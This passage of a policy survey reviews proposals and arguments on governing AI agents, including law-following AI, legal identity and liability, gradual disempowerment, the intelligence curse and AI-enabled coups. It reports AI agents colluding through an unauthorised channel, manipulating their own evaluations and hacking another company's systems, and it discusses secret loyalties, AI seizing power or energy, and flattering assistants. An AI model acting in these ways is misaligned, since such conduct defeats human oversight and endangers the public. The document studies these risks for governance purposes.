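Contracts and fines influence an agent from outside. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing agents to obey the law. It focuses on agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and could therefore commit the crimes that people commit with computers. These agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that the heirs have not yet accepted can owe tax.

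The proposal matters most for agents that work for the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that governments should not entrust agents with public power before verifying that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, like the reluctant official in Dragu and Polborn's model. But since a ruler might retrain it, a court or legislature would need its own access to the system to check for tampering.

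Someone must also decide which laws AI agents have to follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier statement of the idea, proposes only that AI follow some defined set of rules written by people, because following every law seems hard and unnecessary. A critic replies that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway, so developers might do better to encode what people want. One answer is that citizens can read a statute, argue about it and vote to change it, which they cannot do with a company's private estimate of their preferences.

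Another doubt is whether AI agents would have reasons of their own to obey the law. The University of Oxford's lecture notice *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) observes that rules help people partly because people forget things, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. If so, their obedience would depend on training. Experiments can test whether that obedience lasts when nobody is watching, and a later section covers them.

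Salib and Goldstein think training is not enough, and want agents that can be sued and fined. The two approaches do not combine easily. If training fails, an agent that owns property still has something to lose, but an agent with duties and no rights does not, so a court would have to pursue its owner. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step. More than forty scholars discussed it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

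### Who answers for an agent

Courts need to be able to identify an AI agent before they can fine it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that even human identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin state in ancient China imposed surnames on its subjects to tax and conscript them. In Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. Firms today have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents do not yet have a similar system of legal identity.

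Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make someone pay for what an agent does. One is for a government to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company answerable for everything it does. However, courts seldom hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to make $1 million may have no idea how it will try. If the law excused people for an agent's surprises, they would owe less for an unpredictable agent than for a predictable one, which would reward unpredictable designs. If the law held them liable anyway, careful people might avoid agents altogether, though insurance could spread the cost.

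Alternatively, the agent could become a legal person, as a corporation is. People could then sue it in its own name, provided it held assets a court could seize, but those assets would limit any fine. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 and can make $50,000 by cheating. Fines could not deter it, even if courts caught every breach. Its owner might prefer to keep its assets low, use it to take risks and abandon it after a lawsuit. A government that made agents legal persons would need to require a minimum level of assets or insurance, as many governments require drivers to carry insurance.

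Registration would also let people keep records of an agent's conduct, so that future customers could avoid agents that cheat. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify such records. They also ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. People usually have to move away or wait years for a fresh start, but a software agent can get one in seconds by taking a new name, unless the registry ties it to an operator who cannot change identity so easily.

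### Rival AI systems as a check

These schemes need someone who can tell what an agent has done. The science fiction writer David Brin would leave much of that work to other AI systems. His idea of "reciprocal accountability" starts from the observation that people notice a rival's mistakes more readily than their own. In a passage quoted on the Foresight Institute's website, Brin says people would feel safest if they could see "a great diversity of mega minds" competing under civil rules and holding one another to account.

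The institute's book *Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, similarly favours a world with many centres of power, in which people and AI systems cooperate voluntarily. Secure software and cryptographic contracts would help them cooperate, since a program can hold a payment until the other side has delivered. This reduces the need for trust in small exchanges, although software cannot decide whether a surgeon was negligent or a translation is any good.

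Michael Anissimov, replying to Brin, objects that AI systems may not care about an invitation to join civilisation. The human wish to belong evolved over millions of years in social groups, and a machine will not have it unless someone builds it in. The Foresight Institute post answers that gratitude is unnecessary, because belonging is so advantageous that AI systems will have no other rational choice. In the table's terms, this answer assumes that *p* stays below *c*. It also leaves open whether AI systems will choose to cooperate with people, since they may find each other more useful.

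Rivals can also collude. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they mention evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. AI agents may also be able to read each other's source code. Two such agents could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, if each were written to cooperate only when the other's code contains the same condition. People could not join such a pact, because no one can inspect their minds in this way.

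In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam describes a case from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. Around 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. The case shows that agents can organise without permission. However, these agents were taking the same company's tests and had little reason to oppose one another, so the case is stronger evidence about groups with a common interest than about Brin's competing minds.

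Törnberg proposes seven design principles and illustrates them with scientific publishing. He also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that applies several of the principles.

1. Those who benefit must contribute. An operator earns the right to submit papers by having its agents review others. Operators may respond with superficial reviews or by trading favours.
2. Authority must be accountable and open to challenge. Editors keep their posts by performing well, and authors can appeal. Promotion for past performance may still entrench the first editors.
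3. Different jobs need separate decisions. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and a separate process decides how much attention it deserves. The two may coordinate badly.
4. Judgments must be independent. Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different families of models, and write their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Even so, models that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes.
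5. Criticism must lead to correction. The journal rewards agents for repeating experiments and finding errors, at the risk of attracting pointless or tactical complaints.
6. People set the goals and agents choose the methods. Agents may then chase whatever the goal measures and miss unexpected discoveries.
7. People must test the rules and revise them. Experiments can show whether agents pursue a stated goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate.

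Törnberg presents these as hypotheses and proposes testing them on matched groups of agents under different rules. He holds operators responsible because they can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, so its reputation means little. The fourth principle is the hardest to meet outside a journal, because thousands of firms may run agents, but if most use models from a few developers, there are far fewer independent checks than there appear to be.

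### When one side stops needing the bargain

Copying also weakens the case for trade. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. An AI system with more valuable work to do might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the maintenance more efficiently.

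An AI system can copy itself, so its time is not scarce, unlike a person's. It is more likely to be short of chips or energy. A system short of chips could gain by hiring people, since they do not need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable system might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, but no contract could ensure this. Even where trade continues, comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on.

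Copies may also act together. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals would amount to a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. Brin's proposal would then lack rivals to watch one another, and Hanson's would lack a second robot with its own property to protect. Markets may not prevent this. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. The fast multipliers take over, until machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

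Treaties between states and Indigenous peoples show what can happen when the stronger side's position changes. In 1868 the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie with the Sioux, after a war in which the army had failed to secure a road to the Montana goldfields. The government agreed to close its forts along the road and reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. The treaty required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men for any later transfer of the land.

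Six years later an army expedition reported gold in the hills. The buffalo herds were disappearing, and many Sioux had come to depend on government rations. In 1876 Congress refused further rations unless they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877. The government had more to gain from breaking the treaty once gold was found, and less to lose because the Sioux were weaker.

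The Sioux eventually won in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, which consisted of the land's 1877 value of $17.1 million plus interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. The delay made the penalty almost useless as a deterrent. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $105 million in 1980 was worth about $700,000 in 1877, a small fraction of the land's value at the time.

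Hanson's argument suggests a reply. Congress could break the treaty without making any settler feel less secure, because the treaty was a separate arrangement between two peoples and no settler's title to a farm depended on it. If people and AI systems held property under one law, an attack on human owners would alarm every other owner. But a history that Salib and Goldstein cite shows that this alarm may not be enough. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent, foreigners could not recover money they had lent to those in prison, and they grew reluctant to trade with any Portuguese. The damage spread as Hanson would expect, yet the king and the nobility could do little to stop the persecution.

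Salib and Goldstein reply instead that people can prepare before the balance of power shifts. They can limit how AI systems gain power, and can keep the means to seriously harm AI systems that attack. An off-switch that works only some of the time would help. So would a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, since losing that production would hurt AI far more than people. People still write the laws that apply to AI and decide how much computing power it gets, whereas the Sioux could not set the terms on which settlers arrived or decide how fast the army grew. But people would have to set the limits while they can still enforce them, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it will probably be hard to tell when AI systems are about to become strong enough to resist.

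## The case that institutions serve people only while they need them

Salib and Goldstein worry about AI systems becoming strong enough to resist people. More pessimistic writers think people could lose control of their institutions even if AI systems never resist. They argue that governments and companies have served ordinary people mainly because these institutions could not run without them, and that AI removes that need.

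*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument most fully. In its terms, people have explicit control over institutions when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy, and implicit control because institutions need workers, soldiers and officials. Implicit control operates even when nobody intends it. For example, a dictator who never holds an election still has to feed the army. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

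### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. These two facts are connected. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they gain by it, and shoppers can pay for it because employers need the shoppers' work. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the sums, but someone still had to know which sums to do. If AI can do both, most households will no longer get money from wages. Strikes and boycotts will also lose their force, because employers can replace strikers and people without wages have little spending to withhold.

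This could begin before AI is better than people at everything. An employer pays payroll taxes on human workers and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, few of which apply to software. Students who think AI will soon do a job also won't train for it, and companies that think the same won't pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people is another reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more economic decisions. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so food and housing become unaffordable even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

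States would also need their citizens less. A government that lives on the profits of AI companies loses less when its citizens are badly educated or refuse to cooperate. AI could also help its police predict protests and break them up early. Elections might continue, but politicians who ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them would decide less and less themselves, and voters would change little by replacing them. Governments have reasons to rely on AI anyway. It could cost less than officials and would not take bribes or refuse orders for reasons of conscience, and a government that did not use it might fall behind its rivals.

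In a less familiar argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as competing to spread from person to person. Harmful ones spread too, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work might keep such an ideology alive without human followers.

Their example of a pattern that spreads through machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. This is weak evidence for the larger claim, since people did most of the spreading and the character did little harm.

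One institution may be unable to repair another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues argue, the burden would shift onto the state. People would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, which would give it a hold over them. If they responded by demanding more direct votes on policy, the state would become more exposed to whatever an AI-made culture persuaded them to want. Companies can also influence other institutions, as tobacco companies did when they used their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, compares the usual replies to a shell game. States can regulate economies, and culture can influence states, but the declining need for people weakens all of them at the same time.

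Institutions could stop serving people even if no AI system misbehaves. A bank's system can lend as the bank wishes, and a ministry's system can draft the rules the ministry asks for. Adopting these systems is also sensible, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would therefore not be enough to keep institutions serving people.

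Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, giving people AI delegates to represent them, and restricting AI ownership of assets. The last suggestion is nearly the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein propose. Owning property may discourage AI systems from fighting, but it also lets them gain economic power peacefully.

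Limits on AI's influence cost money, so those who evade them gain an advantage, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by examining the incentives of companies and states. They think powerful actors look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those actors' hold on power.

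The process begins in large companies, which stop hiring junior staff once AI does their work for less. As the systems improve, the companies replace managers too. Those that keep their staff out of loyalty lose to competitors that replace them. The state then collects less tax from wages and more from AI companies and their business customers. Schools and small-business support no longer bring in revenue, so a state that keeps paying for them may fall behind one that spends the money on data centres. By then, citizens no longer have wages or the threat of a strike as leverage to make the state fund schools and small businesses again.

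The argument applies even to jobs that people would always prefer a human to do. Parents may want human teachers for their children, but Drago and Laine point out that this preference gives nobody a reason to fund the schools.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Drago and Laine compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes as a warning sign. In 2022 it averaged 11.5 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

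Proponents of this view cite research on ancient weapons to show that incentives shape societies in the long run. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could carry bronze weapons dominated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more equal. The example supports the idea that rulers share power with the people they need, but it offers little evidence of how long a modern constitution could last once rulers no longer need the people.

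Drago and Laine propose three remedies, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise.

**Avert** means using technology to prevent catastrophes, partly because a catastrophe could lead to concentrated power. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague, frightened voters might accept a government monopoly on AI, and that monopoly would control most of the economy. Drago and Laine instead propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They oppose both a global regulator that could halt AI training and a single national AI project.

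**Diffuse** means spreading AI widely. At first, workers would get tools that make them more productive without replacing them. Later, each person would have an AI system adapted to their own knowledge and judgment, which would earn income for them. Price matters because a system that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company replacing an employee, but few individuals could afford one of their own.

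**Democratise** means tying institutions more closely to citizens, so that institutions keep serving people as the incentives change. Drago and Laine do not trust institutional reform alone, because the intelligence curse may take hold before the reforms are finished. They want diffusion to keep people economically useful for longer, which would give political reform more time.

It is unclear how long this would work. A company has no reason to choose a tool that assists its workers if one that replaces them costs less. Drago and Laine concede that assistance is a temporary answer, and in April 2025 they expected it to last at least a few years. That period looks shortest in software, where agents already often finish a day's work unaided.

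A deeper problem with the long-term plan is that a personal agent can earn money from its owner's knowledge only while that knowledge is useful. After that, the person only owns a machine, and their income depends on someone enforcing that ownership.

### Whether owners would be safe

Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that shares in an AI company won't protect their owners if AI replaces workers, although many people who expect this replacement hope they will. The essay assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and for less money. Owners are then as unnecessary as everyone else, because AI systems can run the companies without them and a government can order what it wants directly from the AI systems. The owners are left with only a legal title, which the government enforces.

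Governments normally respect property partly because people who fear confiscation stop investing and working hard. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and pays 40 of it in tax. If the government seizes the company, the managers leave and earnings fall to 25, the government is 15 a year worse off. Borretti imagines an AI system that responds to its own expropriation with "you're absolutely right!" and returns to work. If such a system ran the company, earnings would stay at 100 after a seizure, and the government would collect all of it instead of 40. In the terms of the previous section, the government's outside option would be worth more than keeping the bargain.

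Borretti expects this to happen during a war. The government would need factories, and the owners would sue to keep them but have no army to stop the government from taking them. Human officials would lose power next, because they need sleep and know only a fraction of what the AI systems know. States that let AI make more of the decisions would win, so presidents and generals would eventually do little more than pick from a list that an AI system had prepared.

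Borretti thinks the rich have little political power, and says this is the main point of disagreement. That view is open to doubt. Rich people fund election campaigns, and many officials own shares, so a government that abolished private ownership would hurt some of its own members. The argument also depends on AI systems obeying whoever controls the state. Under the proposals for law-following AI, a company's systems would refuse to help with an illegal seizure, though a legislature could get around this by making the seizure legal.

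Borretti also admits that people might keep useful roles alongside AI, in which case a government would still lose something by driving them away. The conclusion about owners is therefore less certain than the essay's title suggests. But the reasoning still undermines the idea that property can replace wages as a source of security. Someone who lives entirely on property can't fall back on work if the state stops protecting that property and employers no longer need people.

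### Customers and competition

Companies also need customers, which might give them a reason to keep people prosperous. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this hope in an economic model. Consumers buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities up to luxuries, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, controls the cheapest production method, which requires skilled staff. AI cuts every owner's costs by replacing these staff, but it also eliminates the middle class that bought the luxuries.

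An example with invented numbers shows how this divides the owners. Suppose every worker earns 120 after AI arrives. Each good sells for 10 and costs 2 to make, so workers buy the first 12 goods, and the makers of those goods earn 8 per customer. The makers of the other goods sell almost nothing. If the government takes half of all profits and shares them equally among workers, each worker gets another 80 and can buy 20 goods.

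| Good | Profit per customer without the tax | Profit per customer with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 12th | 8 | 4 |
| 13th to 20th | 0 | 4 |

Makers of luxuries therefore want a basic income and makers of necessities don't. An owner who could set policy alone would choose a basic income just large enough for people to afford that owner's product. If the government could not collect enough tax for this, the owner would prefer to restrict AI and preserve the skilled jobs. But if owners compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities are willing to pay more. When lobbying also decides the tax rate, they win and there is no redistribution.

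Saint-Paul assumes that the owners hold all political power, so the model cannot show whether they would hold it. In the model, workers also still earn a wage for unskilled labour. Drago and Laine expect that wage to disappear too, and they doubt that powerful actors need ordinary customers if they can get what they want directly from machines. A government wants control of territory, a billionaire may want to colonise Mars, and companies can sell energy, chips and robots to one another.

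Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, focuses more on who would own the AI. The paper explores a worst case, which it does not present as likely. AI companies can sell the same product to every industry in every country, so a few firms in the United States and China might end up supplying much of the world's mental labour. Governments that fear losing to a rival, and need growth to pay for pensions, would have reason to help them. They would exempt these firms from rules on land, energy and copyright, finance them, and shield them from competitors. Carvalho calls the resulting partnership "the AI complex". A firm inside it could punish a whole country by cutting off its service, with an effect much like that of a general strike.

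Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool for limiting these firms' power, but the government that picked the winners would have to enforce it. Cheap rival models might limit that power more. Carvalho thought this had become much more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that others could download.

Even fierce competition among AI companies would not make people necessary again. Carvalho expects elites to stop supporting schools and welfare once they can do without workers and soldiers, however many AI companies there are. People may also stop learning skills that AI already has, making themselves easier to replace. Competition could even speed this up, because replacing a worker becomes cheaper when AI companies undercut each other.

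### Whether people would react in time

In June 2026, Séb Krier replied to this line of argument that people and institutions react, so the outcome is not fixed. This is a good objection to Borretti, who compares the process to natural selection and expects it to continue to the end. It is weaker against the other accounts, because Kulveit and colleagues say people can still intervene, and Drago and Laine wrote their essays to propose how.

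In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the fullest case for expecting a reaction. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the loss of influence worse. The society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to upheaval. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of replacement could set off strikes or mass movements before AI can replace most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

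This makes it hard to believe that people would do nothing. But their reaction would not necessarily help them, and in the bank example it destroys the bank.

Goldstein and Salib add that pessimists underestimate how well liberal institutions have steered societies past predicted crises. The Industrial Revolution is an encouraging precedent because, as Carvalho tells it, the upheaval led Western governments to provide public schools, pensions and health care. They did so because they feared revolution, at a time when factories and armies needed large numbers of people. The precedent shows that people with bargaining power can win reforms, but pessimists claim that people will lose that power.

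Tom Davidson accepts some of this but expects a different result. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson points out that when wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems that do what their owners want can invest for them and warn them of danger. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could then agree not to give up control. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people, unless AI systems have aims of their own. Davidson guesses that every human losing power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

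Defenders of the 2025 paper doubt that formal authority would still bring real control. Britain's tax office still bears the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. But Parliament's side executed one English king and Parliament later deposed another, so the example looks more like an open struggle for power than a gradual drift.

Davidson also tries to make the opposing case as strong as possible by imagining a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete for users. Many people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. They treat those who still want honest advice as political opponents, and ignore even careful studies showing that their own AI misleads them. People remain free to react but no longer see a reason to.

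In the main argument, though, Davidson is optimistic about timing. Gradual problems leave time to understand them, AI could help solve them, and anyone who stood to lose everything would have an enormous incentive to act. The reply is weakest on this last point, because people with an incentive to act may not be able to.

People may also recognise the danger late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse before it has taken over every task. If that is right, workers would have the least reason to use their bargaining power when it is greatest. They could still vote after wages fell, so they would have some time to respond through elections. But Drago and Laine worry that people could recognise the danger and lose their jobs within a single election cycle.

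Krier (2026) had accepted part of the pessimists' argument that January, in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Krier argues that if powerful people can easily get whatever they want done, others can no longer rely on the slowness and waste of organisations to protect them, and the rules matter "more than ever". Krier concludes that the most useful work in the coming years is to improve democracy, the separation of powers and other constitutional safeguards.

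Krier's reply therefore refutes the claim that the outcome is inevitable, but not the argument that institutions serve people only while they need them. People can react while governments and companies still need them, but this will protect them later only if it produces safeguards that others will enforce after that need has gone. A later reaction would come mainly from those who still control AI, and they have more reason to protect their own position than everyone else's.

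## The case that a few people could seize power, or that AI could be given it

People could also lose control of their institutions abruptly. A small group might use AI to seize power by force or fraud, or people might conclude that AI would govern better than they do and give it authority permanently. Either could happen even if engineers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their owners intend.

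### How AI could make a coup easier

A general who overthrows a government needs soldiers to march on the capital, and then officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the electricity on. Any of them may refuse, like the reluctant officials in Dragu and Polborn's model. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They mean systems that surpass the top human experts at the work most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

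The most direct way to seize power is to replace people with machines loyal to one person. Armies will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but an army that fears a rival may deploy them before anyone has settled whose orders they obey. A head of state could then press for systems that put presidential commands above the law. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in the ministries could be enough if it watched opponents, censored the press and wrote propaganda until elections no longer threatened the ruler.

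The new ruler could even use AI to replace the people who helped with the coup, which gives them a good reason not to help. In Myerson's model, supporters join a leader whose promises they can trust, and they can't trust a leader who will soon have no use for them. A plotter is therefore most vulnerable while AI can do much of the work but not all of it, because the coup still needs people who can expect to be replaced.

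AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk of this. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with loyal AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, without any other person knowing. An entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

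Companies have already automated some of the work through which employees could discover such a plot. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic says its AI model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. People may still review that code and could notice a hidden loyalty in it. But they would have to find it before they could object, while an engineer ordered to plant it could simply refuse.

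A few officials or executives could keep the best AI systems for themselves and use them to gain power until a coup became feasible. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) mentions an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies could safely release some internal models at all. Holding back a dangerous model may be prudent, but it also leaves only a few people with access to it.

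In a summary for the forum LessWrong, Davidson and colleagues compare AI-enabled coups with an AI takeover. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself or for the group that controls it. They rate the two dangers as similarly important and say coups get much less attention. They add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and expand from there.

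Hadshar also thinks power could concentrate without a coup. In a podcast episode that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances will carry over to AI, since they evolved over centuries to work at human speed. If a court took six months to rule a surveillance programme illegal, an agency with a vast AI workforce could finish that programme and start several others before the ruling.

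All of this depends on how fast governments adopt AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, armies and ministries will keep employing people for decades. But a plotter may not need to automate the whole army, because a few loyal units around a capital have often been enough for a coup, and a government could automate those units first.

### How likely a seizure is

In November 2026 Forethought, the research group behind the coup report, published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) in its newsletter. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Power would then be far more concentrated than it is today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 percent.

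The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it is not an overall forecast. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from such futures at about 11.5 percent, and would then have to add the risk from futures in which AI is harder to control.

The author warns that the ranges are wide and that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Splitting a large guess into smaller ones can reveal a forgotten step, but errors in the smaller guesses carry through to the total. The figures are more useful for comparing routes to power than for judging how worried to be.

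Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, their share is smaller because a government would notice one of its own companies growing dangerously strong and could step in.

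A head of government already has an army, a police force and the authority to keep a project secret. In an alliance with an AI company, the leader could protect the company from regulators and prosecutors, and the company could supply an AI workforce that does not refuse orders.

The 8 percent estimate may be too low. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that governments will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every country's military would depend on it. A government might then have to use a company's own systems to stop that company. For now it could switch suppliers, because the leading companies are within a few months of one another and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could become enormous, and no other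 supplier would be good enough.

### Safeguards against a seizure

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to adopt rules against misuse and build technical measures to enforce them. They also want the companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and to share their most advanced systems with several outside groups so that no one has exclusive access. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

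Using several suppliers is a good defence against AI systems with secret loyalties. If one company's drones joined a coup, other companies' drones could resist it. But having several suppliers would not help against a president who ordered all of them to make their systems put presidential commands first. The systems themselves would have to refuse illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

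Sharing advanced systems is also risky, because a model that could help a parliament detect a plot might help a terrorist design a weapon. The safest compromise is probably to give courts, legislatures and independent auditors access without releasing the model to everyone.

It is harder to get governments to act. If most of the risk comes from heads of government, many of the safeguards need the consent of the people they are meant to restrain, and a president who hopes to stay in power indefinitely will not agree to tighter limits. Legislators may impose limits anyway while they are unsure who will win the next election, because each party then has a reason to restrict what the winner can do with AI. A party that expects to keep control no longer has that reason.

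### The handover dispute of November 2026

The other danger is a handover, in which people deliberately transfer decisions from themselves and their institutions to AI. Some people building AI consider this one of the better outcomes. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an engineer at a large AI company who expects an AI system to rule humanity permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. The engineer does not want AI to rule, but sees no other option after superintelligence and prefers it to everyone dying.

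Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said in a lecture that people share the expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. The published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presents these as his personal views, not OpenAI's.

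Nobody has measured how many people in AI safety support handing power to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 percent. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before writing the essay, so the estimate is an impression from a small circle of people.

The argument became a public dispute on 25 November. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, made public during litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

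Mills connected this view with past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei spoke of wanting to leave decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

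Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it carry out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He expects automating such tasks to save many lives. He would still consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, or to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself. According to Castro, he compared government by AI to autocracy, which people should reject even when it makes decisions more efficiently.

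凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports that Amodei also said people may want to take part in some activities that AI does better, so that they continue to understand and control what matters to them.

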